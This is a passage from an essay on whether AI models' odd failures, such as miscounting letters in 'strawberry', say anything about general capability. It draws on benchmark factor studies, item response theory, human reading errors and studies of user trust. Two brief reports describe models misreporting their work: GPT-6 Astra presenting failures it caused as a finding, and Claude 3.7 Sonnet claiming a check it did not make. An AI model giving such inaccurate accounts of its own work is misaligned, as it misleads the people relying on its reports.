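
Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that companies have begun to specialize, for example in models that reason at length or use tools. If that were true, we could infer less and less about other areas from a failure in one. But the last row has only four models, too few for the shuffling test. Even with seven models, a share of 64% or more came up by chance one time in twenty, and with four it would happen more often. So we can't tell from the 64% whether the general factor has weakened, or whether these four models have one at all.

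The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but a narrower range of general ability among later models could explain it without specialization. Suppose general ability varies among models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each test adds separate variation with a standard deviation of 5. General ability then accounts for 400 / (400 + 25), or 94%, of the variance in a test. In a group of similar models, where general ability varies by only 2 points and the test-specific variation is the same, it accounts for 4 / (4 + 25), or 14%. The 92% comes from a period with a wide range of ability, which included both Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores, and GPT-4. Later models also scored closer to full marks on some of the benchmarks, which leaves less room for scores to vary together.

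### What one question reveals

These studies compare whole tests, but a screenshot shows a single answer. Item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions, connects the two. It gives the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The number b is the question's difficulty, the level of ability at which the chance of success is one half. The number a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the question.

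The information that an answer carries about θ is

a<sup>2</sup>P(1 − P).

If a model would answer a question correctly half the time, the question's information is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 when a = 0.3 and 4 × 0.25 = 1 when a = 2. About 44 questions with a = 0.3 therefore provide as much information as one with a = 2. Likelihood ratios also depend on a. If a strong model is one unit above a question's difficulty and a weak model is one unit below it, a wrong answer is 7.4 times as likely from the weak model when a = 2, but only 1.35 times as likely when a = 0.3.

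Information also depends on P. If a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly, even the question with a = 2 provides only about 0.08. So the strawberry question is nearly useless for ranking models that have all learned the answer, as is any question that every model gets wrong.

As with repeated miscounts, the information adds up in this way only if the answers are independent, so 44 questions about "strawberry" and similar words would provide much less information than 44 unrelated ones.

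Kearns uses a version of the formula for multiple-choice tests, in which the curve starts from a floor c, the chance of guessing right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is 0.25, so a correct answer can never be more than four times as likely from a strong model as from a weak one. An explained failure can have a similar effect at the top of the curve. If some obstacle stops even the ablest models from succeeding more than a fraction d of the time, then

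P = d / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An able model now fails at least 1 − d of the time, and no model can fail more than 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore at most 1 / (1 − d), however good the question would otherwise be. In the worked example, highly capable models miscounted 85% of the time when tokenization interfered, so d = 0.15 and the ratio is at most 1.18.

### Where letter tasks fall

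The large factor studies have little data on letter tasks, which we would most like to know about. None of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used involves letters, and neither do Krakauer's five. Kearns's analysis omits word sorting, which depends on the order of letters, because its source did not report scores for every model. The closest task in that data is "ruin names", where a model has to pick the one-letter change that turns a name into a joke. Model size explained 52% of the variation in its scores, the most of any of the 19 tasks. But choosing the funniest option takes more than spelling, so this is weak evidence about letters.

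In October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained five matched pairs of token-based and byte-level models, which allow a rough estimate of how closely letter swapping tracks general capability. Among the five token-based models, scores for swapping letters correlate with general scores at 0.94. Both rose with model size, so they look closely linked. Across all ten models, the correlation is only 0.23, because even the smallest byte-level model can swap letters.

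The 0.94 also makes a single failure look more informative than it is. The smallest token-based model swapped letters correctly 4% of the time and the largest 18%. We can estimate the task's discrimination, a, from these rates because item response theory sets the log odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal to a(θ − b). The log odds rise by 1.66, from −3.18 to −1.52, while the general score rises by 10.1 points, or about 2.7 standard deviations for these five models. Dividing 1.66 by 2.7 gives a discrimination of about 0.6. At the average success rate of 8%, one question carries about 0.03 units of information, so matching the good question in the example would take more than 30 of them. One wrong answer can't reveal a consistent difference between models, but a long test can, because it averages out the noise.

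Scores on letter tasks don't all correlate closely even with one another. In the scores that Uzan and Pinter collected from seven models, finding a letter's first position correlates with finding its last position at 0.93, but counting a letter correlates with these tasks at only 0.58 and 0.70. Mistral-7B also beat a model ten times its size at counting, perhaps because its guessing habits happened to produce right answers. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, but the results give us a reason not to treat "bad with letters" as a single trait with a single relationship to the general factor. Someone could fill this gap with little effort by adding a few letter tasks to one of the large tables and estimating their discrimination among models of similar size and date.

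### The record since 2024

We can also judge the failures of 2024 by how later models performed. If miscounting letters had been a sign of a deep limit, the successors of the models that miscounted should have done poorly on harder tasks.

Even then, miscounting was not a sign that a model was weak. Krakauer placed the 19 models on a scale from 0 for Llama 2 to 100 for o1-preview, the best model. GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT for much of 2024, scored 86, well above GPT-4's 58. Over the period Krakauer studied, scores rose by about 34 points a year in competition mathematics and 9 points a year in general knowledge. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

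Language models also got better at programming. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that leading models do better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Anyone who concluded from models miscounting the r's in "strawberry" that language models would never do serious mathematics or programming was wrong.

This is evidence against using the failures to forecast the field's progress, but it doesn't show that the models of 2024 were more capable than critics thought. GPT-6 Astra is a different system from GPT-4o, and OpenAI credits it to years of work on the first stage of training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A critic who said in 2024 that GPT-4o could not prove a famous conjecture was right, even if the miscount was a poor reason for saying so.

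There was also no comparison group. The leading models of 2024 all read tokens, so we can't compare the later progress of models with good letter skills and models without them. Letter counting and mathematics improved over the same years, as almost everything did, so release date would explain a strong correlation between them as well as a direct link would. A fair test would measure the letter skills of many models from 2024 and check whether those skills predict how much each developer's next model improved in mathematics, after allowing for size and spending. The history of the leading models is only one case, or a handful if we count each company separately.

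The failures that people notice have changed too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as close to human experts on most intellectual work done with a computer, but still uneven. Mollick thinks the unevenness is harder to describe now because it no longer consists of simple errors. This fits the best models better than the products most people use, since ChatGPT's voice mode was still miscounting the e's in "seventeen" in September.

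### Equal scores, unequal work

If one general factor explained nearly everything, two models with the same overall score should be about equally useful. The research group Epoch AI has tested this. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its staff also give models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees.

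In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A month later, the models' successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

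We shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact size of the gap. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so two complete failures could lower an average by about 18 points. The tasks also come from a single organization. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks skew toward ones that are hard for models.

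Still, we should expect models with equal scores near the top of the scale to perform differently on individual tasks. A general factor can explain most of the difference between Llama 2 and o1-preview but very little of the difference between two leading models. The leaders barely differ in general ability, so most of the difference comes from their particular strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Its two-point overall lead is uncertain, since Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166.

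The same weakness shows up on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but call it bad at software engineering. For someone choosing a model to write software, that weakness would matter more than the overall ranking, and far more than whether the model can count letters.

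In Epoch's October tests, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher could make the same mistake, but Epoch could not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's from a letter-counting test or an overall index.

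## What human misreadings and misspellings show

When a language model miscounts letters, defenders often point out that people make silly mistakes too. An engineer may misspell "necessary" and still build good bridges. This comparison could help us estimate how often an able system fails when a known cause is present, a number the worked examples had to invent. Psychologists have measured this rate for several human errors, including one very similar to miscounting letters.

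### Letters that readers miss

In 1966 the psychologist D. W. J. Corcoran asked people to cross out every e in a passage of prose. They missed 4% of the pronounced e's, 15% of the silent ones and 32% of the e's in "the" (Corcoran, 1967, *Acoustic Factor in Proof Reading*).

People may overlook silent letters because they partly listen to the words in their heads. But the e in "the" isn't silent, so people must miss it for some other reason. Position may account for part of the gap between 4% and 15%, because people missed an e more often the later it came in a word, and silent e's usually come at the end.

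The psychologist Alice Healy proposed in 1976 that readers miss letters in "the" because the word is so familiar. On this account, readers process letters, words and phrases at the same time. Once they recognise a very common word as a whole, they move on before they have finished processing its letters. Psychologists call this tendency to miss letters in common words the missing-letter effect. Koriat and Greenberg (1994), in *The extraction of phrase structure during reading*, rank it among the most robust findings in reading research.

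Healy's larger units resemble tokens, since byte-pair encoding also turns the most frequent strings into single units. But the letters of "the" reach a reader's eyes, whereas a model receives only a number for the whole token.

Koriat and Greenberg instead attribute the missing-letter effect to the grammatical role of common words like "the", "for" and "on". In their account, readers use these function words early on to work out how a phrase is built, then turn their attention to the words that carry the meaning. *Age Changes in the Missing-Letter Effect Reflect the Reader's Growing Ability* (Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino, 1998) reviews the evidence. People find the n in "on" more easily in "on switch" than in "on my way", where "on" has its usual grammatical role. They also miss more letters in the made-up word "fol" when it replaces "for" than when it replaces "fog". Familiarity can't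 explain that difference, because the made-up word is the same in both places.

Familiarity still matters, though. In an experiment cited in *Aural and Written Language Elicit the Same Processes* (Laplante, Geraghty and colleagues, 2023), readers missed more t's in "time" and "cost" than in "tine" and "cyst". Laplante and colleagues favour a third account, in which attention leaves a word sooner when the word is common or has a grammatical role. In their study, French-speaking students either read a text and looked for a letter, or heard the text and listened for the matching sound. Listeners also missed more targets in function words, so the size of the units on the page can't fully explain the effect. The effect remained when the words arrived one at a time and people couldn't look ahead.

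These accounts disagree about how the letters get lost, but on all of them the errors are a by-product of fluent reading.

### Errors that skilled readers make more often

If so, better readers should make more of these errors. Greenberg and colleagues compared 55 second graders, mostly aged 7 to 7½, with 48 college students. Each passage contained a function word and a content word with the same target letter, such as the o in "to" and "do". The participants read at their normal speed, circled the letter wherever they noticed it, and then answered questions about the story. They were not allowed to go back for letters they had missed.

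| Word containing the letter | Missed by second graders | Missed by college students |
|---|---|---|
| "to" (function word, much more common) | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| "do" (content word) | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Function word about as common as the content word | 25.5% | 55.5% |
| Content word about as common as the function word | 14.6% | 13.8% |

Suppose a reader is either one of these second graders or one of these college students, and we don't know which. If the reader misses the o in "do", the likelihood ratio is 12.3 / 1.6, or about 7.7, in favour of the second grader. If the reader misses the o in "to", the ratio is 41.4 / 52.1, or about 0.8, which slightly favours the college student. The two words differ by one letter, and someone who saw only the uncircled o's would probably treat the errors as equally bad.

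The last two rows are harder to interpret. Greenberg and colleagues used "it" as the content word, although Koriat and Greenberg had listed pronouns among the function words four years earlier. They also paired "it" with "at" for the students and with "in" for the children, so those rows compare the two age groups on different pairs of words. The results still suggest that how common a word is isn't the only factor.

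Saint-Aubin, Klein and Landry, in *Age changes in the missing-letter effect revisited*, also found that the missing-letter effect grows with age. Age is only a rough stand-in for skill, but there is some evidence from children of the same age. In a 1978 study by Adam Drewnowski, described by Greenberg and colleagues, good readers in first grade were more likely to show the effect than poor ones.

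The experiment accidentally tested what happens when letters are easier to see. The first adults who searched for the letter i missed almost none. Greenberg and colleagues suspected that the dot made it stand out, so they printed a version without dots, and adults then missed i's about as often as they missed t's. The dot helped these readers in roughly the same way that typing spaces between the letters helped ChatGPT.

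This research supports the defenders' claim that an able system can miss letters in plain view for a reason unrelated to low ability. It doesn't support the stronger claim that such errors are a good sign in a model. Among the token-based models that Wang and colleagues trained, the larger ones made fewer letter errors. Unlike a reader, who acquires larger units by becoming fluent, a model gets its tokens from a developer before training starts.

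The conditions were also much harder for the readers than for the chatbots. The readers had to search for letters while following a story, whereas the "strawberry" question names a single word and asks only about its letters. We would expect all the students to answer correctly if someone had simply asked them how many o's are in "to". The 52.1% is therefore a fair estimate of how often able people miss a letter while reading for meaning, but a very poor estimate of how often they would fail the question that people put to ChatGPT. The person asked to count the e's in 77 is still the better comparison for that question.

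### Lines that look unequal

Some human errors persist even when people are asked about them directly and look carefully. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two horizontal lines have the same length, but the fins at the ends of one fold back over the line, while those on the other spread outwards. The second line looks longer, even after you have measured both with a ruler.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such cases to argue that perception is partly closed off from what we know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains Fodor's idea of an *encapsulated* system, one that can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In Fodor's words, the data available to perception include "considerably less than the organism may know". You remember what the ruler showed, but the system that judges length can't use that memory.

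Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, makes the related claim that knowledge does not affect what he calls early vision, the part of seeing that works out shapes, sizes and distances. Knowledge can affect where we direct our attention before this stage and how we identify things after it. He contrasts early vision with solving a crossword or understanding a newspaper, where new information readily changes the result.

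In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, Fodor (1988) objects to using tricks and workarounds as evidence about a system's abilities. Paul Churchland had argued that people can switch at will between ways of seeing an ambiguous drawing, such as the duck-rabbit. Fodor answered that they do it by moving their eyes to a different point. He compared Churchland's argument to claiming that you can choose your heart rate because you can touch your toes a hundred times or take a nap. These choices affect your heart rate indirectly, by changing the conditions your heart responds to.

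Spelling a word out before counting its letters works in a similar way. It gives the model new input that is easier to count, without changing how the model reads the original token. This is a good solution, just as a ruler is for the Müller-Lyer lines. But a model that counts correctly after spelling may be as bad as ever at counting letters directly from the token, and the problem will return when nobody thinks of the workaround.

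Experience might also change the system over a longer period. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 1966 study by Segall, Campbell and Herskovits in which adults in Western cultures were more prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert were nearly immune. *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2013) uses such findings against Fodor. It argues that what people see in childhood affects how strongly they experience the illusion, but accepts that adults can't dispel the illusion just by knowing about it.

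A popular explanation of the illusion, that growing up among rectangular rooms and buildings trains people to read the fins as corners, is now in serious doubt. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute the idea that the illusion is a by-product of culture, and Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports on their case.

Both kinds of cause occur in models. The developer sets the tokens, but what a model learns about their contents depends on its training. Sims and colleagues showed this by teaching a small model which tokens spell the same string. An error that can't be corrected during a conversation may therefore still be easy to remove with more training.

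If the 1966 figures are right, Western adults fell for the illusion more often than Kalahari hunter-gatherers did, but this doesn't show that the hunter-gatherers were more intelligent. One group can fail more often than another because of what it has been exposed to, and the same is true of language models.

The usual defence of a miscount compares it to the illusion in which equal lines look unequal, but omits that people who have measured the lines will say they are equal, even though they still see a difference. Pylyshyn separates how things look from what we believe, and distinguishes a persistent illusion from a person's refusal to change their mind. A first wrong count could be like the look of the lines. But ChatGPT's voice mode again gave the wrong number of e's in "seventeen" after spelling the word out, which is like measuring the lines and still saying they are unequal.

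### Counting characters in a line

The closest thing to a visual illusion found so far in a language model comes from a study of line breaks. Emails, code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that learns from them has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

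In one of their examples, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The model should write the next word if it is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters with the space, but start a new line if it is "aluminum", which would bring it to 51. The input doesn't state the line width or the length of any token, so the model has to work these out.

Several of the model's attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line has so far. They count about four characters for each token since the last line break, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to calculate how much room is left. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the internal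 count in the "aluminum" example with the count for another position, which changed whether the model broke the line.

The count is approximate, since probes after the second layer had a typical error of about five characters. Even so, by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability, for every line width tested from 15 to 150 characters.

Claude 3.5 Haiku receives text as tokens, yet it learned to keep track of far more characters than "strawberry" contains, which is evidence against the view that tokens make counting characters hopeless. The model may do this better than it counts r's for two reasons. It needs to know only each token's length, not which letters the token contains. Keeping track of characters also helps the model predict ordinary training text at the end of every line, while counting a particular letter rarely helps.

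Gurnee and colleagues then looked for a way to disrupt the count. The heads that measure a line normally attend to the previous line break. In records of code changes, these heads also attend to the symbols @@, which mark a place where the count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it too, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

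They also tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 79%, but a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few pairs, most of them related to code, lowered the probability sharply. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. They also produced the illusion in a second task, where they explicitly asked the model to compare two lengths.

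The explanation of this failure is unusually convincing because the researchers first understood the mechanism and then used it to find an input that would make it fail, rather than explaining a failure they already knew about. Knowing the cause also lets us estimate how widely the failure applies. Ordinary prose seldom contains @@, so the error is little evidence of how the model does on most tasks, and almost none of its general capability.

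Gurnee and colleagues don't claim a direct analogy between the model's errors and human illusions, but they suggest that both may come from applying a learned expectation where it doesn't belong. The model's errors resemble the missing-letter effect at least as closely, since a habit that usually helps produces both. Nobody has shown that such a habit causes the "strawberry" error. A defender who cites the line-breaking study can say that some model errors are by-products of skill, but would need separate evidence that the "strawberry" error is one.

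### Spelling and intelligence

Few people are unable to count the letters in a word, but many spell badly, and others judge them for it. That judgment has some statistical basis, because nearly all mental tests, including spelling tests, correlate positively with one another. This is the pattern behind the general factor of intelligence.

Suppose the correlation between spelling and IQ is 0.4, an invented figure slightly below the average that Ilić and Gignac give for pairs of mental tests in people. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If all we know about a stranger is that their spelling is one standard deviation below average, our best estimate of their IQ is

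100 − 0.4 × 15 = 94.

The standard deviation around that estimate is 15 × √(1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup>), or 13.7, only slightly below the original 15, and the stranger still has about a one in three chance of being above average. These figures assume a proper spelling test. One misspelt word in an email is much weaker evidence, and may be just a typing error.

Even this weak signal can disappear in two ways. One is that we learn more about the person. If we have worked with them for ten years, or have seen their results on a long and varied set of tests, their spelling adds almost nothing to what we already know, even if we can't explain why they spell badly. We are usually in this position with a widely used AI model, since anyone can look up how well it programs.

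The other way is to learn the cause, and dyslexia is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists it among the impairments that brain damage can produce in people whose other mental abilities are normal. This suggests that reading and writing depend on mechanisms that can fail separately. Most dyslexia is developmental, though, and its relation to intelligence has been harder to settle, partly because of how specialists used to define it. They commonly diagnosed dyslexia only in children who read much worse than their IQ would predict, so children with low IQs who read equally badly often didn't qualify. Such a rule makes diagnosed dyslexia seem to have little to do with low intelligence, whatever its cause.

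In 2011 Hiroko Tanaka and colleagues tested whether the distinction corresponds to anything in the brain. They scanned 131 children in two samples during tasks involving the sounds of words. Poor readers with high IQs and poor readers with low IQs showed similar patterns of reduced activity in areas associated with reading. This is good evidence that the same difficulty can occur at different levels of intelligence. The value of the explanation also depends on whether the difficulty is equally common at every level, which the study doesn't establish.

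Return to the stranger, and suppose we learn that dyslexia fully accounts for the bad spelling. If dyslexia is equally common above and below the average IQ, our estimate goes back to 100, and the chance that the stranger is above average goes back to one half. If dyslexia were twice as common below the average as above it, the chance would be

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/3,

which is where it stood before we knew the cause. The explanation would be correct and would restore nothing.

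The old diagnostic rule has a counterpart in arguments about AI. When a model that has done impressive things miscounts letters, people look for a special cause and find the tokenizer. When a small, unimpressive model makes the same mistake, they are more likely to attribute it to low capability, even though that model reads tokens too. If we accept the tokenizer explanation only for models we already consider capable, explained failures will seem to have nothing to do with low capability because of how we chose the cases.

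### Where the comparison breaks down

The human cases show that a narrow failure and high ability can go together, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens in models.

People can usually catch a misreading by looking again. Participants in the letter-detection experiments were not allowed to, because a reader who goes back over "the" letter by letter will find the e. A model that answers in one pass is in a similar position to those participants, while a model that can write out its reasoning is more like a reader with time to check. We therefore shouldn't excuse an error that a model makes after many steps of reasoning in the way we excuse a hurried reader's mistake.

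People also learn from having their mistakes pointed out. Someone who has missed a doubled word in an important letter may read the next one more slowly, or ask a friend to check it. A mistake normally doesn't change a deployed model's parameters. The model can use a correction that is still in its input, and some products store notes from earlier conversations, but otherwise many users can get the same mistake by asking the same question.

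The third difference is how far we can generalize from one individual to another. People have much the same visual system and, within a language, much the same experience of print. When a psychologist finds that students miss half of the o's in "to", we can roughly predict how other fluent readers will do, and we already know that most of them manage their lives well enough. Models differ more in relevant ways, as their different habits in counting lists showed, so a harmless explanation for one capable model's error may not apply to another model.

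We also know from shared experience what usually accompanies an error in a person. Someone who can prove theorems can almost certainly count the letters in a word, and an adult who can't count them will usually have serious difficulties elsewhere. If we expect the same of a model, its miscount looks far more alarming than the failure rates among models justify. We can also overrate a model if it answers fluently and we assume it has the common sense that a person who gave that answer would have.

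### Repeating an error after contrary evidence

People with normal vision see the Müller-Lyer illusion, so we learn little about someone from the fact that they see it. We would learn more if they measured both lines, got the same number twice, and still insisted that one was longer. Similarly, we may learn more about a model when it sticks to an error after its own check contradicts it than when it first makes the error.

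To put invented numbers on this, take the explained miscount from the worked example, where highly capable models fail with probability 0.85 and others with probability 0.95. Now let the model spell the word correctly, so that the letters are in front of it, and ask again. Suppose that 10% of the highly capable models that failed the first time repeat the error, and 40% of the others do. Starting from even odds, the probability of high capability after both errors is

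(0.85 × 0.1) / (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18.

The first error had lowered the probability only to 0.47, because its likelihood ratio was 1.12, while the ratio for the repetition is 4. If the model corrects itself instead, the probability rises to about 0.57.

The real ratio could be smaller, because repetition may have a narrow cause. Once a model has written "three", that word is part of its input, and consistent text is more probable than text that contradicts itself. Developers also have good reasons to train models not to change their answers whenever a user objects, since users are often wrong. A model that repeats a wrong count may be following a pattern that is useful in other cases. But this cause would affect much more than spelling. It could also keep a model from accepting a failed test of its code or a customer's correction to an order.

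A model's failure to correct a miscount is harder to excuse when the model has correctly spelled out the letters than when a user has only said "No, there are four." The spelled-out letters are much better evidence than the user's testimony, which it is reasonable to doubt.

Giving in when a user objects isn't a sign of understanding either. Suppose model A changes 90% of its wrong answers after an objection and 85% of its right ones, while model B changes 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Model A would look better in a viral video about a miscount, because it nearly always gives in. But if half of each model's challenged answers were wrong, only 51% of the answers A changed would have been wrong (0.90 / 1.75), compared with 92% for B (0.60 / 0.65). To find out whether a model can tell when it has made a mistake, we have to challenge its correct answers as well.

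It would be better still if the model could identify its likely errors before anyone objected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have checked its faulty sliding-puzzle solution, and GPT-6 Astra misread the token limit it had set. Both cases are discouraging, but people selected them because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes.

Evidence from inside small models suggests one reason a model might not detect its own error. Probes often found the right count in models that gave the wrong one. People have a comparable limit, if Fodor was right that we have little access to the intermediate steps of perception. When we understand a sentence, we can report what it means but not how we processed its sounds and grammar. A system can therefore contain information that would expose its error and still be unable to use it to detect that error.

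A model's description of its own weaknesses can also be misleading. Since 2024, many web pages have explained that language models can't count letters because they read tokens. A model trained on those pages can repeat the explanation even if it can't predict which words it will get wrong. Someone who has read about the Müller-Lyer illusion in a textbook is in much the same position, though the knowledge is still useful if it prompts them to measure the lines.

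A better test would ask the model to predict whether it will get each item right, then check those predictions. Suppose two models each count the letters correctly in 70 of 100 words. The first is confident about all 100. The second is confident about 60 and gets 57 of them right, and it is unsure about the other 40 and gets 13 of them right. If each model runs a reliable counting program whenever it is unsure, the first still scores 70, but the second scores 97. Neither their unaided scores nor a screenshot of a wrong answer would distinguish the two models.

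## How people judge an AI after seeing it fail

We learn more about a person's ability when they fail at an easy task than when they fail at a hard one. A teenager who can't add 7 and 5 is probably bad at mathematics, while one who can't solve an olympiad problem may be very good at it. The standard models in item response theory also have this property. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge an AI the same way. Doing so is only reliable if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of assuming this "human projection".

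### School mathematics problems

The experiment needed tasks for which the assumption was false. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each one wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether GPT-3.5 would solve it.

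Participants expected GPT-3.5 to do better on problems that people find easier. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. Another group's estimates for a randomly chosen person fell by nearly 7 points for the same increase.

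Each participant then estimated GPT-3.5's chance of solving a particular hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and gave a new estimate. People lowered their estimates more when GPT-3.5 had failed on a problem that was easy for humans. Based on the rate that Dreyfuss and Raux report, a typical easy failure lowered estimates about 5 percentage points more than a typical hard one. A hard success raised estimates about 13 points more than an easy one. Judging an AI by how hard problems are for humans therefore makes people too harsh when it miscounts, and can make them too generous when it passes an exam.

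People may have been right to treat some failures as more telling than others. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a single model, so they know how often GPT-3.5 fails on easy and hard problems, but not how often weaker and stronger models do. If weak models fail easy problems much more often than strong models do, failing an easy problem is better evidence of weakness than failing a hard one, even though GPT-3.5 shows no such pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call projection an error. Someone who knows little about how an AI works can sensibly start by guessing that it will do as a person would.

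The experiment also used an old model, GPT-3.5 from August 2023, and current models would probably solve nearly all of the problems. It is therefore good evidence about how people reason, but weak evidence about which tasks are hard for AI now. Newer studies address that question only indirectly. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined language models that mark pupils' short answers, and found that models do not reliably mark badly on the questions where human markers disagree. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models how hard exam questions would be for students. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the real difficulty at only 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. But this tests what models know about students, and a model could misjudge which questions students find hard while finding the same questions hard itself.

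### All or nothing

A user who judges an AI as having a single level of ability will tend to conclude that it is better than people at everything or worse at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this affects decisions by having participants choose between a person and an AI that was better at only one of two kinds of problem. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants practised by assigning 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten problems of each kind.

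The best choice is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which yields an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving all the problems to the AI yields 13.2, and giving them all to people yields 10.1.

In one version, the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo. In the other, it was a "black box" with no human features. Of the people who saw Morgan, 34% gave it everything and 55% made the best choice. Of those who saw the black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% made the best choice. These figures come from only 117 people. People in an earlier sample of 309 also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, and they told the second sample which problems those were. Even so, the evidence that people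 made better decisions is weaker than the evidence that they made fewer all-or-nothing ones.

### Useless answers about car seats

The third experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When the match goes wrong, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

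Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, users had asked the same question. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable mistakes and the other saw the less reasonable ones.

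Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among people who saw the less reasonable mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

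All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, so the group that saw the stranger ones had no better reason to avoid it. But each participant saw only one set of mistakes and had to guess what kind of chatbot would make them. If worse chatbots make stranger mistakes, it was reasonable for that group to lose more trust, but we can't learn whether they do from an experiment with one chatbot. The experiment does show that people's decisions depend on how strange an error looks, even when the errors are equally bad for the user. A strange error may even be safer, since a parent will see at once that an answer about baby food is a mistake but might act on a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

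### What people think a failure is relevant to

In these experiments, people judged a chatbot on the kind of task they had just seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalize across subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, chemistry, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

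For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They did not expect a right answer about a television comedy, for example, to matter for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues had to train a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and then used more of those pairs, so the 18,972 judgments contain far more changed estimates than a random sample would.

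Their model of people's judgments also predicts that failures change minds more often than successes, with a probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high because of how the pairs were selected, so the difference between them is more informative. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colours barely changes what people expect in chemistry, but a wrong answer lowers their expectations. This looks like human projection, because a person who can't answer the colour question seems unlikely to manage the chemistry.

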